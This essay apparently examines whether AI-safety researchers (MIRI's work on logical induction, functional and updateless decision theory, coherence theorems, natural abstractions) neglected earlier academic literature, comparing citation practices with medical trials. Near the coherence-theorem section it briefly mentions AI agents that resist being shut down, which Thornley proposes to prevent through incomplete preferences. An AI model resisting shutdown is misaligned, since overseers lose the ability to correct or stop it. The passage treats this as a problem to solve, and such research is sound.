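Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on a given day means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75% that day. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of established results. By day *n*, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

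A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the history of prices. It is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence of prices a logical inductor.

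Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on every share is worth $1, so after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead. The market fails the test because the trader's gains have no limit.

A trader can also profit without knowing any mathematics. If "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" each cost 40 cents, buying both costs 80 cents and is sure to return $1. Some sentences can be neither proved nor disproved, so their shares never pay out. The criterion therefore values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems found so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit but its possible gains don't.

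### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that satisfies the criterion:

1. List all the efficient traders. The list is infinite, but the algorithm needs only the first *n* of them on day *n*.
2. Run each trader with a loss limit of $1, again with a limit of $2, and so on, scaling down any order that could break the limit.
3. Combine all of these into one fund, halving the weight for each later trader and for each larger limit. The fund as a whole can then lose at most $2.
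4. Each day, look for prices at which the fund's orders can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true: at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on.

By step 4, the fund never gains more than $1 in total. Suppose some efficient trader could make unlimited gains. That trader makes up a fixed fraction of the fund, perhaps a millionth, and a millionth of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. The other traders can lose at most $2 between them, so the fund's gains would also be unlimited, which contradicts step 4.

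It isn't obvious that the prices in step 4 exist, because the prices and the orders depend on each other. One example is the sentence "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". If it costs less than 50 cents, it is true and buyers profit. Otherwise, it is false and sellers profit. So a trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or more would profit at any price.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by allowing only traders whose orders change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must then do neither at some price in between. When there are many sentences, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the fund buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain from either trade. The algorithm tries one set of prices after another until it finds one that is close enough.

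### Learning ahead of the proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can recognize a pattern of theorems long before anyone proves them individually. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes much longer to run on each successive input, and no general proof covers all the inputs. The *n*th sentence says that the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2. If the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* were below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share, wait for the program to finish, collect $1 and buy another. The trader would never risk more than $1 and would gain at least 5 cents each time. So from some day on, the price must be at least 95 cents, and the same argument works for any other price below $1.

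Another of their theorems gives the answer most people expect for digits of pi so remote that no efficient method can predict them in time. If a tenth of the digits in such a series are 7s and the market keeps charging 5 cents for "this digit is a 7", a trader can buy one share after another and make about 5 cents on each, since one in ten pays $1. If it keeps charging 15 cents, a trader can sell instead. The price on new digits must therefore approach 10 cents. Hacking's weaker consistency rules don't imply this.

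### Earlier guarantees from betting

The betting method has close precedents in work on forecasting. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other number. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain exactly when her forecast is below 50%. Then she can't be calibrated by following a fixed rule. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that she can still succeed in the long run if she chooses her forecasts partly at random and the opponent can't see the random draw. Their algorithm works against every possible sequence of weather.

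This opponent poses the same problem as the sentence about its own price. Foster and Vohra solved it by randomizing the forecasts, and Garrabrant and colleagues solved it by making the traders react smoothly to prices.

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory on bets in *Probability and Finance* (2001). In their games, a forecaster announces prices and a skeptic bets against them without ever going into debt. The forecaster's prices are discredited if the skeptic becomes infinitely rich. Suppose a forecaster keeps giving a coin a 50% chance of heads, but it lands heads 60% of the time. A skeptic who starts with $1 and always bets a fifth of her money on heads multiplies it, on average, by

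1.2^0.6 × 0.8^0.4 ≈ 1.02

per toss. After 1,000 tosses she has more than $500 million, and she never risked more than her first dollar. The logical induction criterion uses the same test of limited risk and unlimited gain.

Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer came closer still in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005). They proved that if a skeptic's bets change continuously with the forecast, a forecaster who knows the skeptic's strategy can always choose forecasts that keep the skeptic from making money. This is very like step 4 of the algorithm, applied to one event at a time.

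But extending these results to mathematics took substantial work. A bet on tomorrow's weather is settled in a day, whereas a bet on a conjecture may take centuries to settle or never settle. A theory of mathematics also has to assign prices to infinitely many logically connected sentences, including sentences about the prices themselves. The theorem about recognizing patterns ahead of the proofs has no counterpart in a game where every outcome arrives before the next forecast. The priority charge therefore fails against *Logical Induction* as a whole, though the idea of testing beliefs by limited-risk betting was not new.

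### Whether the question was different

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and trace many of them to earlier writers, including Good, Savage, Hacking and Gaifman. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these properties, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten more follow. They conclude that their criterion captures part of "what it means to do good reasoning" under such limits. A philosopher could have said the same about her own theory, so they were answering the philosophers' question as well as a builder's.

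MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, also combines the two. He asks which bets on unproved statements are fair and answers with the theory of algorithms, including models of traders with limited computing power.

However, requiring an algorithm did rule out some of what philosophers had wanted. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that someone who checks more and more cases of a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", should approach certainty that it is true. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves that probabilities with this and several other attractive properties exist. But Garrabrant and colleagues report that Will Sawin and Demski later proved that no computer can even approximate them.

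Mercier and colleagues explain a related difficulty with Gaifman's condition, which in arithmetic forces every true statement to have probability 1 and every false one to have probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true statements, so no formula can define these probabilities and no program can compute them. A logical inductor therefore cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition. Here the defense is right that proving something exists is different from giving an algorithm for it, although Putnam wanted the algorithm too.

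### How strong the guarantee is

Logical induction has all three features that the defense claims for alignment research, but each comes with a large qualification. The algorithm is explicit and a computer could run it in principle, but it tries sets of prices one after another, which takes far too long. Garrabrant and colleagues say it isn't for practical use, but they hope it will help people design practical methods, much as Shannon's idea of the full game tree helped with chess.

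The guarantee is worst-case because it covers every efficient trader, including those nobody has thought of. But it protects the reasoner only from traders with less computing power than the reasoner itself uses. A trader who could work out remote digits of pi before the market did could make unlimited money.

The guarantee also covers only the long run. If someone replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, the whole sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a finite number of days. The regret bound from online learning is more useful in this respect, since it applies after any number of rounds, though it covers only a fixed list of advisers.

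Faster computers can't remove this weakness. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any threshold below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above the threshold. People could then find out whether any sentence was provable. If it was, the theorem prover would eventually prove it. If it wasn't, its price would settle below $1, so for some threshold the price would be too low after the day the program gave. But no procedure can decide which sentences of arithmetic are provable, so no such program can exist.

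Mercier and colleagues object to the same weakness in other theories. After dropping Gaifman's condition, they construct probabilities that a computer can approximate in the limit, and show that their method can't produce computable ones. They consider such approximations useless in practice because nobody can tell at any stage how close they are. This objection applies to the prices a logical inductor eventually settles on, but not to its prices on a particular day, which a computer can calculate exactly.

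### From beliefs to choices

Savage's question about how to account for the effort of thinking is also still open. A logical inductor doesn't decide which sentences are worth thinking about, and it doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to an agent that faces a long series of decisions and learns only the reward from the option it takes.

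Hypotheses take the place of the traders. They are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent must not keep overestimating her own rewards. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she expects to get, she has to keep testing it until its record shows that the rewards fall short of what it promised. One way to build such an agent is to auction each decision among the hypotheses. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward.

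Suppose she can choose each day between 8 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some new, remote digit of pi is a 7. The ticket pays about 10 cents on average, so a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 9 cents will do better than its promise, and she learns to take the ticket. If she is offered 12 cents instead of 8, she learns to take the money. Nothing is deducted from her payoff for her own thinking, though, unless one of her options is to pay for a calculation.

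She also learns to take one box if she faces Newcomb's problem every day and the predictor is always right. Taking both boxes earns her $1,000 each time. A hypothesis that recommends taking only box B can promise $1 million, and she receives that amount whenever she tests the hypothesis. Unlike an FDT agent, she doesn't have to suppose a mathematical falsehood, because she learns what each choice pays by making it.

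Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer present this as a theory of rational choice without logical omniscience, and their examples, like Savage's, include bets on remote digits of pi. They therefore gave an algorithmic answer to a question about rationality, although the defense treats questions about rationality as separate from questions about algorithms. They also proved which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against each other, a type of result familiar to economists from repeated games. But an engineer whose machine will face an important decision only once gets little help from the theory, because its guarantees, too, apply only in the long run.

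## Does asking a different question excuse a thin literature review?

An author asking a different question may not need to discuss an older literature at length, but she still has to find out what is in it. MIRI's papers are good evidence that she can do this. The different-questions defense fits the work on logical uncertainty better than the work on decision theory or cooperating programs, yet the paper on logical uncertainty has the fullest account of earlier research.

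### The case for reading less

Garfinkel argued that people designing AI had no pressing need to engage with academic decision theory, because philosophers were mostly debating criteria of rightness and the designers needed a procedure. The amount of reading required makes this argument stronger. A commenter under *The Neglected Virtue of Scholarship*, a 2011 LessWrong post by Luke Muehlhauser, pointed out that in some subjects, learning enough to avoid repeating solved problems and refuted ideas takes a great deal of work. If everybody had to do this for every subject they discussed, communities like LessWrong might not exist. Agent foundations draws on at least philosophy, economics, logic and computer science. Someone who spent six months reading each of them would need two years before starting her own work.

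The literature might also be bad. In *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011), Muehlhauser, who became head of MIRI later that year, complained that philosophers spend far too much time debating definitions and reinterpreting dead authors, ignore relevant science, and rely heavily on intuition. He suspected that he agreed with Yudkowsky more than with many LessWrong readers about the value of mainstream philosophy.

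But a low average is weak evidence about the few papers closest to a researcher's topic. Muehlhauser thought some philosophy was good, and he had recently posted a list of useful contributions from mainstream philosophers. In the comments on his post about scholarship, one reader dismissed 99.9% of philosophy as worthless. Another replied that it isn't hard to narrow one's reading to what is relevant and worthwhile. The second reader had already met many of LessWrong's ideas in philosophy, and had earned much approval on the site just by repeating or combining things learned from philosophy.

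Searching for close predecessors also takes much less time than mastering a field. Suppose the search takes two working days and finding a close predecessor would save a month, or about 20 working days. The search is then worthwhile if the chance of finding one is above 2/20, or 10%. For a topic as old as Newcomb's problem, the chance is surely higher.

### How to know that a question is different

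Muehlhauser gave nearly the opposite advice in his post on scholarship. He told readers tempted to tackle a serious question outside their expertise to ask first whose work they could build on. They could usually find out from the Wikipedia article and its references. A commenter recommended doctoral dissertations, because they normally survey a field before adding to it. For someone writing about FDT in 2017, Greene's dissertation *Rationality and Success* would have been a good place to start.

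The excuse is also partly circular, because a researcher who skips a literature on the grounds that it answers another question must already know which question it answers. Titles are a poor guide to this. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* sounds as if it could be about psychology, and a researcher would have to open it to learn that it contains a working program that cooperates with its copies.

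A builder doesn't have to do all the reading herself. Garfinkel knew how philosophers use the term "CDT", and she could reasonably rely on his account of their debate. But his argument covers only the dispute over criteria of rightness. Gauthier and Fisher asked which dispositions serve an agent best, which is close to asking which agent to build. By Garfinkel's reasoning, then, a builder has grounds to read them.

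Studying a literature, citing it and rebutting it are also separate tasks. Someone who has read 20 papers and found them unhelpful doesn't need to spend five pages explaining why, but citing them takes only a sentence or two and lets readers check her judgment. Asking a different question is the best excuse for leaving out a rebuttal and the worst for leaving out citations, yet defenders use it mainly to excuse missing citations.

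### Schwarz's referee report

The best-documented complaint about citation is in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where Schwarz published the main points of his referee report on the FDT paper. He wrote that FDT closely resembles Fisher's disposition-based theory and the proposal in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, that the paper mentioned neither, and that it would be good to explain how FDT relates to them.

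This is a modest request, and it was the fifth of six complaints. But several of the others also concern how well Yudkowsky and Soares knew the theories they criticized.

Schwarz's first complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares gave two different definitions of FDT. In much of the paper, they seem to evaluate an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. Schwarz pointed out that many supporters of CDT already define expected utility this way, so FDT would be a version of CDT with unusual beliefs about what would happen. Suppose the agent can see that the right-hand box is empty. In ordinary English, we would say that if she took only that box, she would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say she would get a million dollars, and Schwarz wanted an argument for this.

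The definition also fails in cases of blackmail. FDT favors refusing to pay because an agent who refuses is less likely to be threatened. But if nobody threatens her, she has nothing to refuse, so she doesn't refuse in the scenario that is supposed to show the value of refusing. Elsewhere, the paper uses a second definition, in which the agent supposes that FDT gives a certain output, not that she performs a certain act. Schwarz recommended using only the second.

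The third complaint was that philosophers support standard decision theories with general arguments, such as Joyce's theorem, as well as intuitions about cases. Schwarz wanted to know which of CDT's conditions on preferences Yudkowsky and Soares reject.

The fourth concerned their claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the problem at hand. Schwarz replied that each side can read "depends" in its own favor. If the word means that behavior is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means what supporters of CDT think it should, Newcomb's problem doesn't qualify, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box.

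Schwarz's sixth and harshest complaint was that the criticisms of CDT and EDT were "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". Yudkowsky and Soares fault EDT for its advice in the smoking lesion problem, but Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had argued that such cases would have to be very unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss only Judea Pearl's formulation of CDT, which Schwarz considered sketchy compared with those of David Lewis, Brian Skyrms and James Joyce.

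One alleged mistake is about certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares write that EDT recommends taking one box unless the agent is already certain that she will take both. The usual formula for the probability that box B is full, given that she takes one box, is

P(full | one box) = P(full and one box) / P(one box)

If she is certain that she will take both, the denominator is 0 and the formula gives no answer. Schwarz guessed that they were treating an option with no defined value as worse than any option with a defined value. He saw no reason to accept this, and noted that many mathematicians and philosophers have defined such probabilities in other ways.

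His remaining complaint, the second on his list, was that they said so little about how to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Discussing Fisher would have helped here too, because Fisher's theory needs no such supposition. By comparing the two theories explicitly, they would have had to defend the most questionable part of FDT against an existing alternative.

Schwarz had recommended that the journal invite the authors to resubmit after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper instead, because the authors had already revised it once and it still had serious problems. Schwarz called this understandable, since leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He attributed the rejection mainly to a lack of clarity and accuracy, not to the authors' position outside academia. He listed four standards for a philosophy paper: a significant point, clear writing, a correct account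 of its place in the literature, and coherent arguments. In his view, the FDT paper met only the first, so the missing citations were not the only reason for its rejection.

### What MIRI's staff conceded

Two MIRI staff members accepted the complaint about the literature in 2019. Shlegeris guessed that Schwarz's objections about Fisher and Gauthier were "completely legitimate", although he found Schwarz's and MacAskill's arguments against FDT itself unpersuasive. Bensinger said the paper did a poor job of putting itself in context because its authors were AI researchers who knew the philosophical literature less well. He added that MIRI wasn't very good at talking to philosophers and had too many other priorities to put in as much effort as he wished.

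Neither of them used the different-questions defense here, even though Shlegeris leaned towards it on other points. Bensinger attributed the omission to unfamiliarity and lack of time. That may make it understandable, but it gives no reason to think Fisher and Gauthier were irrelevant.

Poor communication with philosophers also lost MIRI's researchers the attention of people qualified to find mistakes in their work. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, said in an interview that nobody had written up functional, timeless and updateless decision theory as precisely as CDT and EDT, so she couldn't tell whether they were real competitors or only intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

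### Four reference lists

If a new question made it impossible to write a proper review, all of MIRI's papers on agent theory should have thin ones. They don't:

| Paper | Close predecessors it cites | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017 | Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier (1994), Drescher, Dai | Lists them together in one sentence of the overview |
| *Cheating Death in Damascus*, manuscript | Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier (1994) | Lists them in the introduction and returns to Spohn as a possible exception to a claim about CDT |
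| Barasz and colleagues, 2014 | Howard, McAfee, Binmore, Tennenholtz, van der Hoek and colleagues | Explains where the earlier solutions fall short and proves that the new programs avoid the main weakness |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016 | Good, Savage, Hacking, Gaifman, Garber, Eells | Sets out what they wanted from a theory and reports which of these properties the algorithm has |

Yudkowsky and Soares list 47 works in the FDT paper, most of them by academics, including five on impossible suppositions and several on logical uncertainty. They cite Gauthier's 1994 article but not *Morals by Agreement*, which contains the theory Schwarz had in mind. They don't cite Fisher, and they list McClennen only as an editor of a volume containing someone else's paper. Schwarz may have refereed a different version, but his complaint also fits the public one.

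A long list of citations doesn't show that the sources were read carefully either. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce and say they borrow his theorem about expected utility, but Schwarz went back to Joyce's book and argued that FDT conflicts with the theorem's first two conditions.

Barasz and colleagues list only 20 works, but more than half are about games between programs or closely related forms of commitment. They also show that no program can do best against every opponent, and note that the economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning obtained similar impossibility results in the early 1990s.

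Garrabrant and colleagues used their review as part of the research, checking whether any of the properties that earlier writers had asked for were impossible to satisfy together. Hacking and Eells, for example, had both called for a weaker version of the rule that nobody should be able to make a reasoner accept a sure loss. That weaker rule became the central idea of the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues could then argue that their criterion was good because so many of the other properties followed from it. Without the earlier literature, they would have had to invent their own tests and persuade readers that these weren't chosen to suit the algorithm.

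Yudkowsky co-wrote the paper on cooperating programs, and Soares co-wrote *Logical Induction*. Both had therefore already worked on a paper with a much better literature review when they wrote the FDT paper. Neither a general indifference to academic work nor the novelty of the questions can explain the difference.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Levinstein and Soares published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, defends the same theory. Its anonymized manuscript also omits Fisher and *Morals by Agreement*, which suggests that a selective philosophy journal may not reject a paper for these omissions. But Levinstein and Soares engage much more closely with CDT's defenders, which improves their argument.

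They give several pages to Joyce's account of Death in Damascus. Suppose the agent values her life at $1,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. If *p* is her probability that she will stay, and Death is a perfect predictor, CDT values her options at

staying: 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

fleeing: 1,000 × *p* − 1

On Joyce's account, she keeps adjusting *p* towards whichever option looks better. She stops when the two look equally good, at *p* = 0.5005, and may then choose either.

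Levinstein and Soares then borrow a case from Ahmed in which fleeing is free and she can pay $1 for a coin whose result Death can't predict. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, she has an even chance of surviving. Otherwise she is certain to die. But CDT values the coin at $499 whatever *p* is, and always values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more, so she doesn't buy it. Schwarz doesn't think CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong, but Levinstein and Soares are arguing against a version of CDT that its supporters actually hold, as he had asked. Levinstein and Soares also admit that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided for it to settle the matter.

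Their footnote on Spohn shows how knowing earlier work can improve a claim. In another case, they say that every standard version of CDT forbids the option with the best result. Because they knew Spohn's paper, they could add that his unusual version, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, might be an exception.

### Theorems that nobody had checked

Overlooking a predecessor mostly affects who gets the credit, but misreading a theorem can affect what people believe about AI. Many people in AI safety have argued that a very capable AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because otherwise it would follow strategies that are worse by its own standards than others available to it. They often said that "coherence theorems" prove this.

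The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that alignment researchers cited to show that an agent who doesn't act as if she maximizes expected utility will lose something. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he concluded that none of them proves this. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if she maximizes expected utility if her preferences meet certain conditions. One of these is completeness, which means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent whose preferences are incomplete will lose anything.

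Suppose someone has no preference between a job in law and a job in medicine. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 a year for the law job would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, her preferences are incomplete. The usual argument that this is irrational is that she could make a series of swaps that leaves her worse off. She starts with the law job and swaps it for the medical job, since she has no preference between them. She then swaps the medical job for a law job that pays $100 less than her original one, again because she has no preference.

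Thornley answered that she can make it a rule never to choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Having given up the better law job, she refuses the worse one and stays in medicine. This avoids the loss and leaves her preferences incomplete.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent can also do badly by passing up gains. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed this objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose there is an even chance that she will start with the worse law job and get an offer of the medical job, and an even chance that she will start with the medical job and get an offer of the better law job. The results of two policies are:

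- Always keep the current job: an even chance of the worse law job or the medical job.
- Always swap: an even chance of the medical job or the better law job.

Swapping is better because it replaces the worse law job with the better one and changes nothing else. An agent who keeps what she has whenever she has no preference misses this improvement. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen responded with a rule for agents who plan ahead, and proved that those who follow it avoid strategies that are worse by their own standards. Such an agent can plan to swap here without preferring one profession to the other in general.

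The replies don't establish the original claim, since Wentworth and Lorell needed a new argument with extra assumptions. They do suggest that some incomplete preferences may be unstable in capable agents. At least some people in AI safety already knew that agents with incomplete preferences needn't be exploitable, since Wentworth himself had written this in 2019. Outside AI safety, the economist Robert Aumann had published a theory of utility without completeness in 1962.

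Thornley thought the error had gone uncorrected for more than a decade, though anyone could have found it by reading the theorems' assumptions. Asking a different question doesn't excuse it, because anyone who relies on a theorem has to get it right, whatever they use it for. The error may also have kept designers from seeing a useful option, incomplete preferences, which Thornley has since proposed using to build agents that don't resist being shut down.

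### Natural abstractions and common information

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). They wrote out the theorems and proofs more carefully than Wentworth had, and found gaps between what he had proved and his broader claims. They also criticized him for engaging too little with existing work.

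Wentworth and Lorell have since given a more formal version in *Natural Latents* (2025). Suppose Alice and Bob each receive two random bits, and one of the bits is the same for both. The shared bit has two properties. Either of them can work it out from their own bits, and once someone knows it, learning Alice's other bit doesn't help them predict Bob's. A natural latent is a variable that has both properties, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's model of the world contains such a variable, then under certain conditions another agent's model must contain enough information to determine it.

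Information theorists had studied both properties in the 1970s. Péter Gács and János Körner based a measure of "common information" on what each person can work out alone, and Aaron Wyner based another on what makes the two sets of data independent. Their work also shows why approximation matters, since a theory that required the exact properties would hardly ever apply to real data. If noise flips Bob's copy of the shared bit 1% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure falls from one bit to zero, because there is no longer anything that both people can work out with certainty.

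Wentworth and Lorell asked a different question, which was when two minds can translate each other's concepts. Theirs is one of the better cases for the different-questions defense. But the older results are still relevant to their question, and a researcher who knew them would have seen early that she needed theorems that tolerate error.

Other people within AI safety have made the same criticism of empirical work. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in *Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) that safety researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks were too isolated from other researchers in the field and had repeated or renamed some of those researchers' work. *Alignment Gaps* and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* have since extended the complaint to alignment research in general. Academics and safety researchers in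 Casper's area often study the same networks to find out how they work, so the different-questions defense hardly applies there, but he still found that people had read too little.

### How often medical researchers cite earlier trials

Researchers in other fields also leave out relevant work. Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman measured this in *A Systematic Examination of the Citation of Prior Research in Reports of Randomized, Controlled Trials* (2011). They started with 227 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of the same treatment. For each of the 1,523 trials in these meta-analyses, they counted how many of the earlier trials in the same meta-analysis its authors had cited.

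The median was 21%. Among the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none and another 23% cited only one. Their authors could seldom have said that the earlier trials addressed a different question, since later researchers judged the questions similar enough to combine the results. Robinson and Goodman couldn't tell why the citations were missing, and some authors may have known about trials they didn't cite.

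This rough comparison uses eight earlier works that contain something close to FDT: two by Gauthier (1986 and 1994) and one each by McClennen, Fisher, Meacham, Hofstadter, Leslie and Spohn. Yudkowsky and Soares cite three of them, or 38%. That share is somewhat inflated, since some of these works are easy to identify as predecessors only because Yudkowsky and Soares cited them. Still, the comparison suggests that their omissions were fairly ordinary, and that critics need more than a few missing names to show that AI safety is unusually insular.

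Ordinary omissions can still do harm. In 2005, Dean Fergusson and colleagues examined 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. By the 12th trial, in 1992, the combined results already showed that patients given the drug needed far fewer transfusions. Researchers then ran about 50 more trials in which some patients went without it. The median report cited only a fifth of the trials before it.

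## Does asking a different question justify a separate vocabulary?

Asking a different question justifies a new word only if the existing word would lead readers to a false conclusion. By this standard, alignment researchers needed new words for some things they discussed in philosophers' terms, and some of the words they did introduce were unnecessary.

Christiano thought communities could let their language diverge if they didn't have to talk to each other much. Yudkowsky and Soares did have to communicate with philosophers once they sent the FDT paper to a philosophy journal, because they needed referees to know what they meant by "CDT" and how FDT differed from theories with other names.

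Dai ran into a similar problem when he said in an online discussion that he found it strange that academics had neither taken up UDT nor reinvented it. A commenter replied that it was unclear how UDT differed from McClennen's resolute choice or Meacham's theory, and pointed out that resolute choice has its own section in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s introductory article on dynamic choice. Dai agreed that Meacham's theory seemed equivalent to an updateless version of CDT or EDT, and thought he had seen the paper before and forgotten it. But he still thought no academic had combined updatelessness with the idea that an agent chooses the output of an algorithm. Dai and the commenter had to translate between the two vocabularies before they could tell which part of UDT was in dispute.

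### One word for two things

Psychologists have names for two mistakes people make in such cases. In 1904 Edward Thorndike warned against the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. For example, two questionnaires may both have "anxiety" in their titles, although one covers worrying and the other a racing heart. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things are different because they have different names. His example was intelligence tests and school achievement tests, which he thought measured largely the same thing.

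The term "CDT" (causal decision theory) invites the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. Garfinkel pointed out that philosophers mostly use the term for a criterion of rightness, while alignment researchers mostly use it for a decision procedure. A philosopher who accepts the criterion can therefore agree that "nobody should build an AI that uses CDT", but a listener may wrongly conclude that she has rejected the criterion.

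"Decision theory" is ambiguous in a similar way. Thornley distinguishes normative, constructive and descriptive decision theory. For updatelessness, the normative question is whether it is rational, the constructive question is whether people should build an updateless AI, and the descriptive question is whether advanced agents will make themselves updateless. Someone could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the other two. Even Thornley's labels could cause confusion, since by "constructive" he means "about what to build", whereas mathematicians call a proof constructive if it gives an example of the thing it proves exists.

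Philosophers don't all mean the same thing by "CDT" either, since many define it without mentioning causes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggested that if FDT is a version of CDT in this broader sense, Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with the philosopher John Collins that "causal decision theory" is a poor label. Their reason would be that the relevant "what ifs" don't track causes.

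So if the different-questions defense is right about "CDT" and "decision theory", that is a reason not to use the old words without qualification. Garfinkel's terms R_CDT and P_CDT are ugly but clearly distinct.

### Two words for one thing

Psychologists can check for both fallacies by giving the same people two tests and comparing their scores. Theorists can check by replacing one term with the other wherever it occurs, then seeing whether the theorems are still true and the recommendations are still the same.

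In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz wrote about "precommitment", in which someone who expects her preferences to change restricts her own later choices. Philosophers call the same thing "binding", and their usual example is Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

On LessWrong, "precommitment" has a broader meaning. Chris_Leong, in the site's glossary entry *Pre-commitment*, describes it as deciding in advance how one will act. He notes significant disagreement about what the term means when someone is predicting the agent accurately.

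The broader meaning changes some recommendations. Suppose the stranded traveler in Parfit's hitchhiker owes the driver $1,000 once they reach town. If she has signed a contract with a $2,000 penalty for not paying, under CDT she pays, because paying is cheaper. If she has only decided to pay, under CDT she keeps the money.

People also talk about what an agent *would have* precommitted to, even if she never decided or signed anything. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Bensinger explains UDT as choosing the action "you would have pre-committed to without the benefit of any observations". Meacham's agent does what she would have bound herself to do, so "bound herself" can replace "precommitted" here without changing any recommendation. But a reader can't tell from the word "precommitment" alone whether the agent signed a contract, made a decision or did nothing.

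**Updateless and *ex ante* optimal.** Economists call a strategy *ex ante* optimal if it has the highest expected payoff before the player learns anything. If π is the agent's policy and *x* is what she observes, the expected value of the policy is

EU(π) = Σₓ P(*x* | π) · E(U | *x*, π)

Suppose her policy doesn't affect how likely each observation is, and her payoff after each observation depends only on what she does in response to it. She can then maximize each term in the sum separately. The policy that is best in advance consists of the acts that are best after she updates, so she loses nothing by updating.

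The two standpoints recommend different choices only when one of these conditions fails. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects how likely she is to see a full box. In counterfactual mugging, her payoff after heads depends on what she would do after tails. A theorist can state and prove all this in either vocabulary.

The recommendations also keep their meaning when translated into economists' terms, provided that "UDT agent" becomes "agent who carries out the *ex ante* optimal policy". The words "carries out" are needed because economists don't assume that people will follow a plan just because it was the best one in advance. They call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it will later want to abandon it.

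The translation fails when the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Economists usually assume that players know all of mathematics, including that digit, so paying is never *ex ante* optimal if the digit is odd. A UDT agent may still pay, depending on which calculations she ignores.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "subjunctive dependence" for the link between an FDT agent and her copies. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes it as a case where the results are identical for logical rather than causal reasons. Leslie (1991) uses "quasi-causation" for the link between his stone-thrower and her perfect clone.

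For perfect clones in a prisoner's dilemma, both ideas support cooperation. Both also describe a link that runs in two directions. If one clone's choice settles what the other does, the other's choice equally settles what the first does. Ordinary causation runs only one way, since a thrown stone can cause a bird's death, but the death doesn't cause the throw. Both Leslie and the FDT researchers therefore had a reason to avoid the word "cause".

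FDT and Leslie's idea of quasi-causation may differ when the agents aren't clones. Suppose two companies write programs in different languages that always give the same output for the same input. Under FDT, they compute the same function, so each program should cooperate with the other. Leslie's bird example doesn't settle whether one program quasi-causes what the other does, because the programs are alike only in their outputs. There are hardly any theorems to compare, since nobody has a general theory of the suppositions FDT requires.

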